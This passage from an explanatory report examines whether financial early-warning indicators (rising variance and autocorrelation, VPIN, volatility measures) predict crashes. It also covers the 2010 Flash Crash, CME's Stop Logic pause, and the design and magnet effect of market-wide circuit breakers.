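The researchers also tried mutual information, which can detect more complicated links between successive readings. It seemed to rise before 2008 in the TED spread, and the probability of so strong a rise by chance was 1.8%. But the software caused the rise, because it sorts readings into ten bins of equal width and gives different results when the data contain a few extreme values. The rise disappeared after they corrected for this.

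### Rising variance over 115 years

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, studied the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and four other American and European indices before the more recent crashes. They used the 1,000 trading days up to each market peak, and the Dow peaked at least a month before each crash. Variance in the Dow rose strongly before all four crashes, while autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. This pattern held over a wide range of the more than 1.25 million combinations of settings they tried.

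They then searched 115 years of Dow data for every period in which variance rose almost without interruption (tau above 0.9) and found 16. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before lesser crises, and seven were false alarms.

The count of nine successes in 16 alarms is generous. It includes an alarm that began in June 1926, more than three years before the crash of October 1929, and another that began in December 1995, more than four years before the dot-com crash. The Dow more than doubled between that second alarm and the crash. The count also includes lesser crises, such as an Israeli one in 1983. Only three of the 16 alarms began within a year of a major crash. Going by the dates that Guttal and colleagues list, the alarm was on for about 22 of the 115 years.

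Part of the rise in variance may reflect higher prices. Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016), in *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, examined eleven stock indices from October 2002 to July 2007. Variance in the logarithms of the indices gave no warning of the financial crisis. In cumulative returns, a rescaled version of the same data, it rose in eight of the eleven countries, though not in the United States, where the crisis began.

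A likely reason is that taking logarithms removes the effect of the price level. If an index doubles and still fluctuates by 1% a day, its fluctuations in points also double and their variance quadruples, although the market is no less stable. Guttal and colleagues describe their data as daily closing values and do not mention logarithms, so this effect may have contributed to their result. They also found that the volatility of returns, which does not depend on the price level, did not rise consistently before some of the same crashes.

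Gatfaoui and colleagues got worse results from autocorrelation. It gave no warning of the financial crisis, except perhaps in Portugal. It rose in several countries in late 2005 and early 2006, but this was at best a warning of a brief fall in share prices in May 2006. Nayar and Islam (2024), in *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions*, found no trend in autocorrelation before 20% falls in the share prices of individual S&P 500 companies, though volatility rose weakly.

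### How growing shocks can cause a crash

Guttal and colleagues offer a model in which variance rises before a crash but autocorrelation does not:

du = (−h + ru − u³) dt + σ dW

Here u is the level of the stock index, h is a steady downward pressure on it, and r is fixed at 3. As in the ball-and-bowl model, σ is the strength of the random shocks and dW is a fresh shock at each instant.

1. Without shocks, the market rests where −h + 3u − u³ = 0. When h is 0, this happens at u = 1.73 (a high market), at u = −1.73 (a low one) and at u = 0. The last is unstable, like a ridge between two valleys.
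2. After a small disturbance, the market returns to its resting point at a rate of 3u² − 3. At u = 1.73 the rate is 6.
3. Suppose that h rises slowly while the shocks stay small. The upper resting point moves towards the ridge and meets it at u = 1 when h reaches 2. The return rate there is zero, so this is an ordinary tipping point, and both autocorrelation and variance rise on the way to it.
4. Now suppose that h stays at 0 and the shocks grow instead. The return rate remains 6, so autocorrelation does not change. The variance is σ²/(2 × 6), so it quadruples whenever the shocks double in strength.
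5. With σ at 0.1, the market typically strays about 0.03 from its resting point, and the ridge is 60 times as far away. With σ at 1, it strays about 0.29, and the ridge is only six times as far away. If the shocks keep growing, a run of bad ones eventually carries the market over the ridge, although h is still far from 2.

In this model, rising variance is a real sign of danger, but the bowl has not flattened. Slow and fast fluctuations grow in the same proportion, whereas near a tipping point the slow ones grow more. The Dow data fit the growing-shocks version on this point too. The shocks must grow to give a warning, because simulations with strong but constant shocks showed no consistent warning before the crash.

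The model shows that growing shocks could produce the observed pattern, but it doesn't establish that they caused any particular crash. It also doesn't determine whether such shocks come from outside the market or from traders' reactions to each other. If higher prices explain some of the rise in variance, less of it remains to be explained by growing shocks.

### Whether daily data hide the signal

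Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, suspected that researchers had missed the signal by sampling too rarely. They used records of individual trades of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the Japanese yen, and sampled the exchange rates every 15 or 30 seconds. Their strictest alarm required autocorrelation, variance and the share of slow fluctuations to rise together and reach unusually high values.

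On 6 October 2008 the Australian dollar plunged against the yen within about 15 minutes. Warning signals had appeared up to three days earlier, but most became unreliable when readings were more than two to five minutes apart. Three days of round-the-clock trading contain 17,280 readings at 15-second intervals, but only 12 at six-hour intervals and three at daily intervals.

Wen and colleagues also found that large moves were between 1.7 and 12 times as likely after a recent signal as without one, depending on the currency and the indicator. These ratios are useful to a trader, but they are weaker evidence of slowing down than they appear. The ratio was highest for variance and lowest for autocorrelation. Variance could have a high ratio without any slowing down, because turbulent hours tend to follow turbulent hours however fast a market recovers. A "large move" was any rise or fall in the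 top 5%, so most were not crashes. The researchers had also tuned their settings on the same data.

Their significance test compared the real data with randomly shuffled detrended prices. Shuffling removes the autocorrelation that such prices have even in calm markets. Diks and colleagues avoided a similar method because it can make trends look more significant than they are. Sampling frequency is also unlikely to fully explain the negative results, since Guttal and colleagues reported a similar pattern in one-minute data for several stock market crashes.

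### Tests that include calm periods

As with the bank failures, a study that examines only crashes cannot show how often a signal appears without one.

Bertschinger and Pfante (2020), in *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils*, used an algorithm to date the start of each turbulent period in the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2016. There was about one every five years. They then scored their indicators over the whole period with the measure from the beehive study, in which 0.5 is no better than chance:

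| Indicator | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance growing as it would near a tipping point | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| High recent volatility | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The researchers considered only the one-day forecasts somewhat predictive. Plain volatility scored higher than the pattern derived from the theory of tipping points. Even an indicator that scores 0.70 is a poor alarm for rare events. If its values follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that sounds on 5% of quiet days would catch about 18% of the turbulent periods, with roughly 340 days of false alarms for each turbulent period caught.

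In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) tested seven crashes in bitcoin perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on the price with borrowed money. When the price falls far enough, the exchange sells the losing positions, which pushes the price down further. On 10 October 2025, such a cascade closed more than $19 billion of positions across the crypto market within a few hours.

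Before that crash, the autocorrelation of the price rose significantly with only four of 39 combinations of settings, while the autocorrelation of the total value of open contracts rose with 23. Before a crash in August 2024 the result was the opposite, with 28 for the price and three for open contracts, so the two crashes do not consistently place the signal in borrowing rather than prices. The price gave a signal with most settings before five of the seven crashes and with almost none before the other two, which followed surprise news about tariffs.

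Five out of seven is better than the stock market results, but Garcia Seuma used the ordinary significance test for these trends, which is too easy to pass when windows overlap. A comparison with 300 moments in ordinary trading covered only an order-flow measure, so we don't know how often the price signal appears when no crash follows. Variance rose before nearly every crash, but it also rose in ordinary periods.

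*The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) reports that in South Korean data from 2020 to early 2025, autocorrelation and variance in small investors' trading did not predict when those investors would begin to trade as a herd. Such shifts in trading behaviour are not necessarily crashes.

### Choosing the window after the crash

Someone who studies a past crash has to decide how long a window to use and how smooth a trend to subtract. Researchers have made very different choices:

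| Study | Window | Trend removal | Test of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diks and colleagues | 100 or 250 days | Gaussian filter, 10 days | 1,000 histories built from random returns |
| Guttal and colleagues | 500 days | Gaussian filter, 25 days | Earlier years and three kinds of simulated data |
| Gatfaoui and colleagues | About 280 or 560 days | Gaussian filter, 10 days | Visual comparison of charts |
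| Wen and colleagues | About an hour | Gaussian filter, 24 to 38 minutes | 1,000 random shuffles |
| Garcia Seuma | Half an hour to four hours | Average of the previous 2 to 16 hours | Ordinary test, repeated for 39 settings |

These choices can decide the result. For Black Monday, tau changed from 0.78 to −0.57 when Diks and colleagues used a longer stretch of data and a longer window. A supervisor in October 1987 could have calculated both figures but would have had no record of past success for choosing between them. An honest researcher may also choose the settings that produce a signal because they seem to work. With ten independent settings, each with a 5% chance of a false signal, at least one would produce a signal by chance 40% of the time.

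Trying many settings and reporting all the results helps, but testing 1.25 million settings on one crash doesn't show whether the signal appears in others. Garcia Seuma's signal in open contracts appeared with more than half of the settings in October 2025 but failed on the crash of August 2024. A fair test requires fixing the settings first and then applying them to other crashes.

Researchers also use hindsight to choose where the data end. Guttal and colleagues stopped at the market's peak, but nobody knows on the day that prices have peaked.

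### Whether traders would remove a reliable signal

The Lucas critique applies especially strongly to a signal in public prices, because every trader can calculate it. Investors who expected a crash in a month would sell immediately, so the signal would no longer come a month ahead. Diks and colleagues add that a credible warning could set off the panic it predicts.

This argument explains why a known signal might stop working, but not why autocorrelation failed to rise before the crash of 1929, when nobody was looking for critical slowing down. A broader version also covers 1929. If traders exploit every predictable return to a normal price, the price follows something close to a random walk, which has no normal level to return to. There is then no recovery to slow down, and the autocorrelation that researchers measure depends largely on how they filter the data.

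Rising variance is harder to trade away because it suggests that large price moves are more likely but doesn't show their direction. It can therefore persist even if many investors know about it.

### What a supervisor can conclude from rising variance

If the variance of a price is rising, a supervisor should first check whether the variance of its logarithm is rising too. If it is, price swings have grown in percentage terms, and turbulence is somewhat more likely than usual over the next day or so. Stronger shocks also raise variance, so it can't be used to tell how close the market is to a tipping point or when a crash will happen.

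This is enough to justify asking which firms have borrowed heavily and whether they have cash for margin calls, but not halting trading or raising capital requirements. A supervisor who imposed those measures whenever Guttal and colleagues' alarm was on would have had them in place for about one year in five.

Steady variance is no reason to relax, given the volatility paradox and the chance of a sudden large shock.

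## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Rising variance gives a supervisor at best a day or so of weak warning. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices each fell more than 5% in about five minutes, then rose more than 5% in the next ten. An automatic five-second trading pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped the fall there, but many shares kept collapsing elsewhere. Three researchers later said that an indicator they had designed had signalled trouble hours before the crash, but others dispute this. Times below are New York time.

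### A sale of 75,000 futures contracts

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released a preliminary report in May and their final findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The preliminary report, CFTC and SEC (2010), describes the day as already tense because of Greece's debts. The VIX volatility index stayed flat for most of the day, began to rise at around 1:30 p.m. and was 22.5% above its opening level an hour later.

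The final report centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades electronically at CME. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started an automated programme to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The programme sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the group had combined manual trading with several algorithms and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

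Linking sales to volume can be less cautious than it looks. A large seller usually disturbs a busy market less than a quiet one, but high volume does not always mean that there are many willing buyers. The programme aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, or about 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions, bought some of the first contracts. They began reselling them at 2:41, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds before the pause they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The programme responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

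By then the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1:30 p.m. | The VIX begins to rise |
| 2:32 | The sell programme starts |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders start to sell, and the E-Mini begins to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | CME pauses the E-Mini, which has fallen to 1,056 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading in the E-Mini resumes |
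| 2:45:29–2:47:59 | The 30 shares in the Dow Jones index reach their lows |
| 2:50 | The E-Mini is back at 1,096 |
| About 2:51 | The sell programme finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are trading near their earlier prices again |

Anyone watching the queue of orders live would also have counted sell orders that Navinder Sarao, a London trader active in the E-Mini that day, did not intend to execute. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

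### How Stop Logic worked

The pause came from a CME safeguard called Stop Logic, which checked for chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Investors use these orders to limit their losses, but each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next order. Suppose the last trade was at 1,060, which activates a stop order for 300 contracts, and another stop order for 400 contracts is waiting at 1,057. Buyers are bidding for 300 contracts at 1,057, 200 at 1,054 and 200 at 1,052.

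1. The first stop order sells 300 contracts at 1,057.
2. That trade activates the second order, which sells 200 contracts at 1,054 and 200 at 1,052.
3. The price has dropped eight points, although nobody has made a new decision to sell.

Stop Logic calculated the effect of a chain of stop orders before the exchange executed them. If the chain would have moved the E-Mini by more than six points (about 0.6% at that day's prices), the exchange stopped matching orders for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause.

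Stop Logic calculated the effect that orders already in the exchange's computer were about to have. Unlike an indicator based on past crashes, it needed no baseline from a healthy market and no estimate of how often alarms come true. Its lead time was a fraction of a second, which was enough because the same computer controlled whether the orders went through. It could not detect anything beyond those orders, so it gave no warning at 2:41, when buyers were becoming scarce.

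According to the final report, selling pressure eased during the five seconds and interest in buying increased. The likely reason is that many investors were willing to own US shares at a 5% discount, but too few had orders in the market at that moment. Five seconds is a long time for trading computers, and the pause let new buy orders build up before selling resumed. The sell programme's later trades support this explanation. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and once buyers had returned, the market absorbed roughly 40,000 more in the next six minutes while the price was rising.

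Prices might have recovered without the five-second trading pause, since bargain hunters had good reason to buy. A single episode is not enough to settle the question, but the recovery followed the pause so closely that coincidence seems unlikely. The pause would probably have made little difference if the fall had reflected bad news about the companies.

### Why individual shares kept falling

Stop Logic covered futures at one exchange, and nothing comparable paused trading in the shares in the index. The preliminary report gives the time, to the second, when each of the 30 Dow shares reached its low. All 30 lows came after the futures pause had begun, and 20 came more than half a minute after it. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37, 36% below its price at 2:40, 102 seconds after E-Mini trading reopened.

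Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their trading when prices moved too far so that staff could check the data and the firm's losses. Some firms came back with much lower bids and others stayed out. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but it was one of about a dozen exchanges, and orders could still go to others that had few buyers left.

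A market order to sell takes the best price available, however low. In some shares, the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent that firms posted to meet a formal duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made 11,510 trades at prices at least 90% below those at 2:40, at an average of about 16 cents a share. Only 1.4% of all trades in those 20 minutes were at a loss of 10% or more. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

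The pauses had opposite effects in the two markets because CME stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment, whereas each trading firm in the share market protected itself by withdrawing its own bids. Most of the buyers in the share market therefore disappeared while other people's sell orders kept arriving.

Regulators soon extended the idea of a common pause to shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the SEC approved rules in June to halt a share on all US markets for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. A known threshold may create a magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell before the halt. CME has since linked some of its own markets, and CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes how a pause in a futures contract automatically pauses the associated options.

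The steep fall in the E-Mini began at 2:41, and by about 2:45 more than 200 securities had lost at least half of their 2:00 value. A human supervisor would therefore have had about four minutes to notice the fall, call the exchanges and agree on a halt. Regulators also lacked the necessary data. Each exchange kept its order records in its own format, the same trader could appear under different names at different brokers, and 12 days after the crash the SEC was still assembling a combined record.

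### How VPIN is calculated

A signal that came hours ahead would have avoided this problem. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed one called VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. It is based on a risk to market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell all day. They lose money when the people they trade with know something they don't. If orders become very one-sided, market makers may suspect that this is happening and withdraw, which leaves the market without buyers.

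Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, describe the original calculation for the E-Mini:

1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, here 40,000 contracts. An average day fills about 50 buckets, and a busy hour fills more of them than a quiet one.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket was buying and how much was selling. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so what matters is which side started it. The original version counts all trades in a minute as buying if the price rose during that minute and as selling if it fell. If the price did not change, the minute gets the same label as the one before.
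3. Take the difference between buying and selling, ignore its sign, and divide it by the size of the bucket.
4. Average the result over the latest 50 buckets.

In a small invented example, buckets hold 1,000 contracts and the average covers four of them:

| Bucket | Estimated buying | Estimated selling | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 450 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 700 | 300 | 0.40 |
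| 4 | 250 | 750 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 100 | 900 | 0.80 |

After the fourth bucket, VPIN is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.50)/4 = 0.30. The fifth bucket replaces the first and raises VPIN to 0.48. Because step 3 ignores the sign, heavy buying raises VPIN as much as heavy selling, so a high reading does not show which way prices might move.

### The claim of an early warning

In 2011 Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara published the VPIN readings for the day of the crash. VPIN was in the highest 10% of its past values by 11:55 a.m. and in the highest 5% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the sell programme started, it had reached its highest level in the E-Mini's history. López de Prado told Bloomberg that the measure could have indicated a high probability of such an event two hours ahead. That would have been ample time to check which firms were short of cash or to prepare a coordinated halt.

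Andersen and Bondarenko rebuilt the indicator from a complete record of E-Mini trades from January 2008 onwards. They confirmed that it rose during the day, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash, but found that it set its record only after the crash was over. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) they also report results for a newer version, which divides each minute's trades between buying and selling according to the size of the price change:

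| | Original version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile at 1:30 p.m. | 95.3 | 78.7 |
| Earlier days with a higher reading | 71 (11.7%) | 189 (31.2%) |
| Percentile at 2:30 p.m. | 98.5 | 94.7 |
| Earlier days with a higher reading | 26 (4.3%) | 49 (8.1%) |

The percentiles make the readings look rarer than they were. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so a level that only 1.5% of readings exceed can still occur on many days. An alarm set at the original version's 2:30 level would have sounded on 26 days before 6 May, or about once a month. Some of those days may have been turbulent themselves, because the sample includes the 2008 crisis.

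The averaging in step 4 helps explain the late peak. Each new bucket replaces one of 50, so it can change VPIN by at most 0.02. Trading during the crash had to fill many buckets before the average could reach a record high.

The VIX, which is public, gave a clearer signal that afternoon. At 2 p.m. the VIX divided by its average over the previous month was close to its 99th percentile, while the newer version of VPIN was at about its 80th. Andersen and Bondarenko don't claim that the VIX predicted the crash, and in this comparison they don't count how many earlier days had an equally high ratio, which is the stricter test they apply to VPIN. But if a number traders could already see was more unusual than VPIN, it is difficult to argue that VPIN added much.

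### Measuring imbalance or trading speed

Andersen and Bondarenko's second objection concerns what the original VPIN measures. Its buckets have equal volume, but it labels trades minute by minute. When trading speeds up, fewer minutes fit into a bucket, and each label covers more contracts. They illustrate this with one sequence of trades for 1,000 contracts, which they replay at different speeds:

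| Speed of trading | One-minute blocks in the bucket | Measured imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
| 2 times | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 2 | 0 |
| 4 times | 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 times | 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 times | 1 | 1.00 |

At the original speed, three of the minutes count as buying and three as selling. Each group contains 500 contracts, so they cancel out. At six times the speed, all the trades fall into a single minute in which the price drops slightly, so the whole bucket counts as selling. The measured imbalance goes from its minimum to its maximum, although the trades are the same.

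Even if a coin toss decides whether each minute's volume is labelled buying or selling, the expected imbalance is higher when a bucket spans fewer minutes. It is 0.25 with ten equal one-minute blocks and 0.50 with two, and a single block always gives an imbalance of 1. In the last seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, so the E-Mini was filling a 40,000-contract bucket roughly every 11 seconds. At that rate, one minute's trading filled several buckets, most of which would have had an imbalance of 1 regardless of who was buying or selling.

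To remove the effect, Andersen and Bondarenko labelled trades in blocks of equal volume. Their measure had almost no link with trading volume, and high readings went with low volatility, the opposite of the original result. The measure rose before the crash, but not to an extreme level. They accept that fast trading can itself be a sign of stress. However, a supervisor can measure trading speed directly, without VPIN.

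### What remains in dispute

In a 2014 rejoinder, as quoted by Andersen and Bondarenko, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara objected that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and conclusions they had not drawn. The three had moved on to the newer version, but the 2011 claims about the crash came from the original one.

The two sides still disagree about how extreme the readings were. The rejoinder states that VPIN stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash. In Andersen and Bondarenko's data, the original version had been above its 95.3rd percentile for a full hour by 2:30, and it had stayed at least that high for an hour on 39 earlier days. The teams used different data suppliers and slightly different periods, which might explain part of the gap. Andersen and Bondarenko offered their series to other researchers to check.

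They also disagree about how to label trades. VPIN's designers group trades because they consider individual ones too noisy to label reliably at high speed. Andersen and Bondarenko cite a test by Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko on hundreds of Nasdaq shares, in which the best grouped method mislabelled 20.3% of trades, compared with 9.2% for a simple rule that labels each trade by the latest price change. The designers' better objection is that the side that starts a trade may not be the better-informed one, since an informed investor can post an offer and wait. If so, even perfect labels would not measure what VPIN is supposed to measure. This objection weakens the case for trade-by-trade labels, but it leaves VPIN with no agreed standard of accuracy.

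The most important disagreement is over what benchmark VPIN should have to beat. A group that included researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried 16,000 combinations of VPIN settings. With suitable settings, volatility was above average after 93% of VPIN readings beyond the 99th percentile. Andersen and Bondarenko made the same kind of forecast for the S&P 500 from current volatility alone, and every reading above the 95th percentile preceded above-average volatility. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers many futures contracts and the second covers one market at a daily horizon. Both tests are very easy to pass, since volatile periods tend to last and above-average volatility is much less extreme than a crash. But Andersen and Bondarenko are right that VPIN needs a benchmark, because an exchange has no reason to act on it if it forecasts no better than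 recent volatility.

### VPIN as a trigger for halts

An exchange could build VPIN into an automatic rule. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara gave the example of a temporary halt whenever the indicator passes its 90th percentile. Andersen and Bondarenko's figures for the newer version show how often different thresholds would have stopped the E-Mini:

| Threshold | Share of days with a halt | Roughly how often |
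|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 16.2% | Every six trading days |
| 95th percentile | 8.4% | Every 12 trading days |
| 99th percentile | 3.1% | Eight times a year |

A threshold at the 99th percentile would have caused the fewest halts, but on these figures it would not have stopped trading before the crash, because the newer version was only at its 94.7th percentile at 2:30. A threshold at the 90th would have stopped trading in time, but it would also have caused halts on about 40 days a year. That might be acceptable if each halt lasted a few seconds, but it would not be if each lasted long enough for people to investigate.

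The choice of version matters even more for single shares. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that VPIN with trade-by-trade labels correctly identified 91–93% of episodes of toxic order flow in their Nasdaq shares, while the grouped version identified 64–70% and raised more false alarms. These scores measure how well each version recognises one-sided trading, but an exchange would also need to know how often such trading leads to a price collapse that a halt could prevent.

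Grouped labels also become less accurate in busy, volatile markets, when a halt rule would depend on them most. Stop Logic avoided this problem because it did not need to infer traders' motives.

### Price spikes faster than human reaction

The 2010 crash took minutes, but some price collapses end before a person could notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) studied sudden moves in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. They defined a crash as at least ten consecutive downward ticks with a total fall of more than 0.8%, and a spike as a rise by the same measure. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 crashes and spikes, well over ten per trading day across the market.

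Johnson and colleagues found that crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds were much more frequent than longer ones, and that their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in check, and someone who sees a danger needs about a second to respond physically. A crash that lasts 0.65 seconds therefore ends about 0.35 seconds before even a trader who reacts to the first tick can respond. The researchers suggested that only machines interact on these timescales. In their model, very fast programs have few strategies to choose from, so crowds of them make the same trade at once.

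The timing is hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) concluded that large market orders, not high-frequency trading, were the main cause of at least 60% of the events they examined. Such an order can use up all the best bids and move on to worse ones within milliseconds, even without a crowd of competing programs. Large market orders are also more common in financial crises, which could more simply explain why the events multiplied around 2008. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends the comparison to 2014 and 2021, also treats human traders' behaviour as a possible cause, while acknowledging that people have little chance to intervene.

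The choice of safeguard depends on the cause. If one oversized order moves the price, a broker or exchange can check its size before it reaches the market, and no live indicator is needed. If many programs move the price together, each order may pass that check, and only monitoring of the whole market could detect their combined effect.

Halting a share at every such event would also stop a lot of harmless trading. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost reversed after a single trade. But fewer than 40% had fully reversed within 100 trades, so waiting for the price to correct itself would often fail. The 10% threshold that the SEC approved in June 2010 is more than 12 times the 0.8% move that Johnson and colleagues counted, so most small spikes would not trigger it.

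## Market-wide trading halts in China, the United States and South Korea

Pausing trading in a single share does little to stop a fall across the whole market, so many exchanges also have a market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all shares once an index has moved by a set amount. Because the breaker responds to an actual fall rather than predicting one, its signal is never false in that sense, but the halt may still be unnecessary if the fall was a reasonable response to bad news.

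*Critical Market Crashes* gives the usual argument for halts, which is that brokers can use the time to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect more margin (the cash that backs borrowed positions). It also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in October 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against halts, since countries with unstable markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

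### Thresholds and halt lengths

The United States introduced its circuit breaker in 1988, after the crash of the previous October. All the thresholds below count from the previous day's closing level:

| Market | Index | First halt | Second halt | Closure for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 | 5%, 15 minutes | None | 7% |
| United States | S&P 500 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% |
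| South Korea | KOSPI | 8%, 20 minutes | 15%, 20 minutes | 20% |

China's rule covered rises as well as falls. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains that the first two levels in the United States apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. South Korea's exchange stops trading only after the index has been down at least 8% for a full minute. The largest difference is the gap between the index moves that trigger the first halt and the closure, which was two percentage points in China and is 13 in the United States.

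### China's four days with a circuit breaker

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% between June and August 2015. China's securities regulator responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. The market reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, according to the timeline in Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*:

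| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading between halt and closure | About 6 minutes | About 1 minute |

The market had opened at 9:30 on 7 January, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, explained that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", as quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

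If we treat the 5% fall as a warning of the closure, the lead time was 21 minutes on the first day and 16 on the second. Investors could not trade for 15 of those minutes on each day. They knew that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading until the next day, which gave anyone who might need cash a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. On 7 January they had also seen the market close this way three days earlier.

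### How a halt can bring itself closer

In the magnet effect, the rush to trade before a halt pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Chen, Petukhov and Wang built a model in which this happens even though nobody panics and everybody has the same information. They later published it with a fourth author, Hao Xing.

In the model, investors hold shares that pay one dividend at the end of the trading period, T. The expected dividend D changes with the news. An investor who expects it to grow at a rate μ, and who had the market to himself, would value the shares at

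value = D × e^((μ − σ²)(T − t))

where t is the present time and σ measures how uncertain the dividend is. Optimists have a higher μ than pessimists. The effect then develops in the following way:

1. Optimists borrow from pessimists to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can sell some whenever prices fall, so the debt is manageable.
2. The price is roughly an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth. In an invented case, optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the shares at 100, while pessimists value them at 92. The price is about 99.
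3. The index hits the threshold and the market closes for the rest of the period. Anyone still in debt would now be unable to sell, however far the dividend fell, and might be ruined. Optimists therefore have to be free of debt by the time the market closes.
4. If nobody borrows, nobody can lend, so the pessimists must also keep all their wealth in shares. They agree to do so only at their own valuation. The closing price is therefore 92, even though they own just a tenth of the wealth.
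5. Optimists see this coming and reduce their debt as the index nears the threshold. Their sales lower the price and make it more volatile.

Surprisingly, the disturbance is worse when there are few pessimists. If the two groups in the example were equally rich, the price would already be about 96 and would have only four points to fall, instead of seven. The effect is also stronger early in the day because, in the formula, the gap between the valuations grows with T − t, which is how long a closure would trap investors.

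Higher volatility raises the chance of reaching the threshold. For a price that moves randomly with no trend, the chance of falling by a distance d within an hour is about

2 × Φ(−d/s)

where s is the typical size of an hourly move and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The next table uses invented volatilities to show the pattern that Chen and colleagues found in their model:

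| Distance to the threshold | Typical hourly move without the rule | Typical hourly move with the rule | Chance of a halt-sized fall without the rule | Chance of a halt with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 point | 1.0 | 1.5 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.1 points | 1.0 | 2.0 | 92% | 96% |

Fear of a trading halt makes the index more likely to fall to the threshold when it is at an intermediate distance. The rule makes no difference when the index is far away, and an index that is already very close is almost certain to reach the threshold anyway. A regulator who picks a threshold by counting past falls will therefore expect too few halts, because those falls happened when traders had no halt to fear.

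The model shows the harms of a circuit breaker better than its benefits. The 2017 draft deliberately assumes a market that works perfectly, with no missing information and no runs that a halt could interrupt. It also keeps the market closed until the end of the period. That resembles China's 7% closure, whereas a 15-minute halt should frighten investors much less. Even in the model, a tight threshold makes the very largest daily price ranges rarer. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that investors as a group tend to lose from a circuit breaker if most trading serves to share risk, and may gain if much of it is irrational speculation.

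To test the model, the researchers used every trade in E-Mini futures between 2013 and 2020 to measure how far the US market was from its nearest threshold at each moment. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market neared a threshold, trading volume rose, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and sharp downward moves became more likely.

The model predicts this, but markets usually become more volatile when they fall a long way, with or without a circuit breaker. The index reached the threshold on only four days in that period, all in March 2020, so the most informative observations come from very few episodes. A stronger test would compare similar falls with and without the rule.

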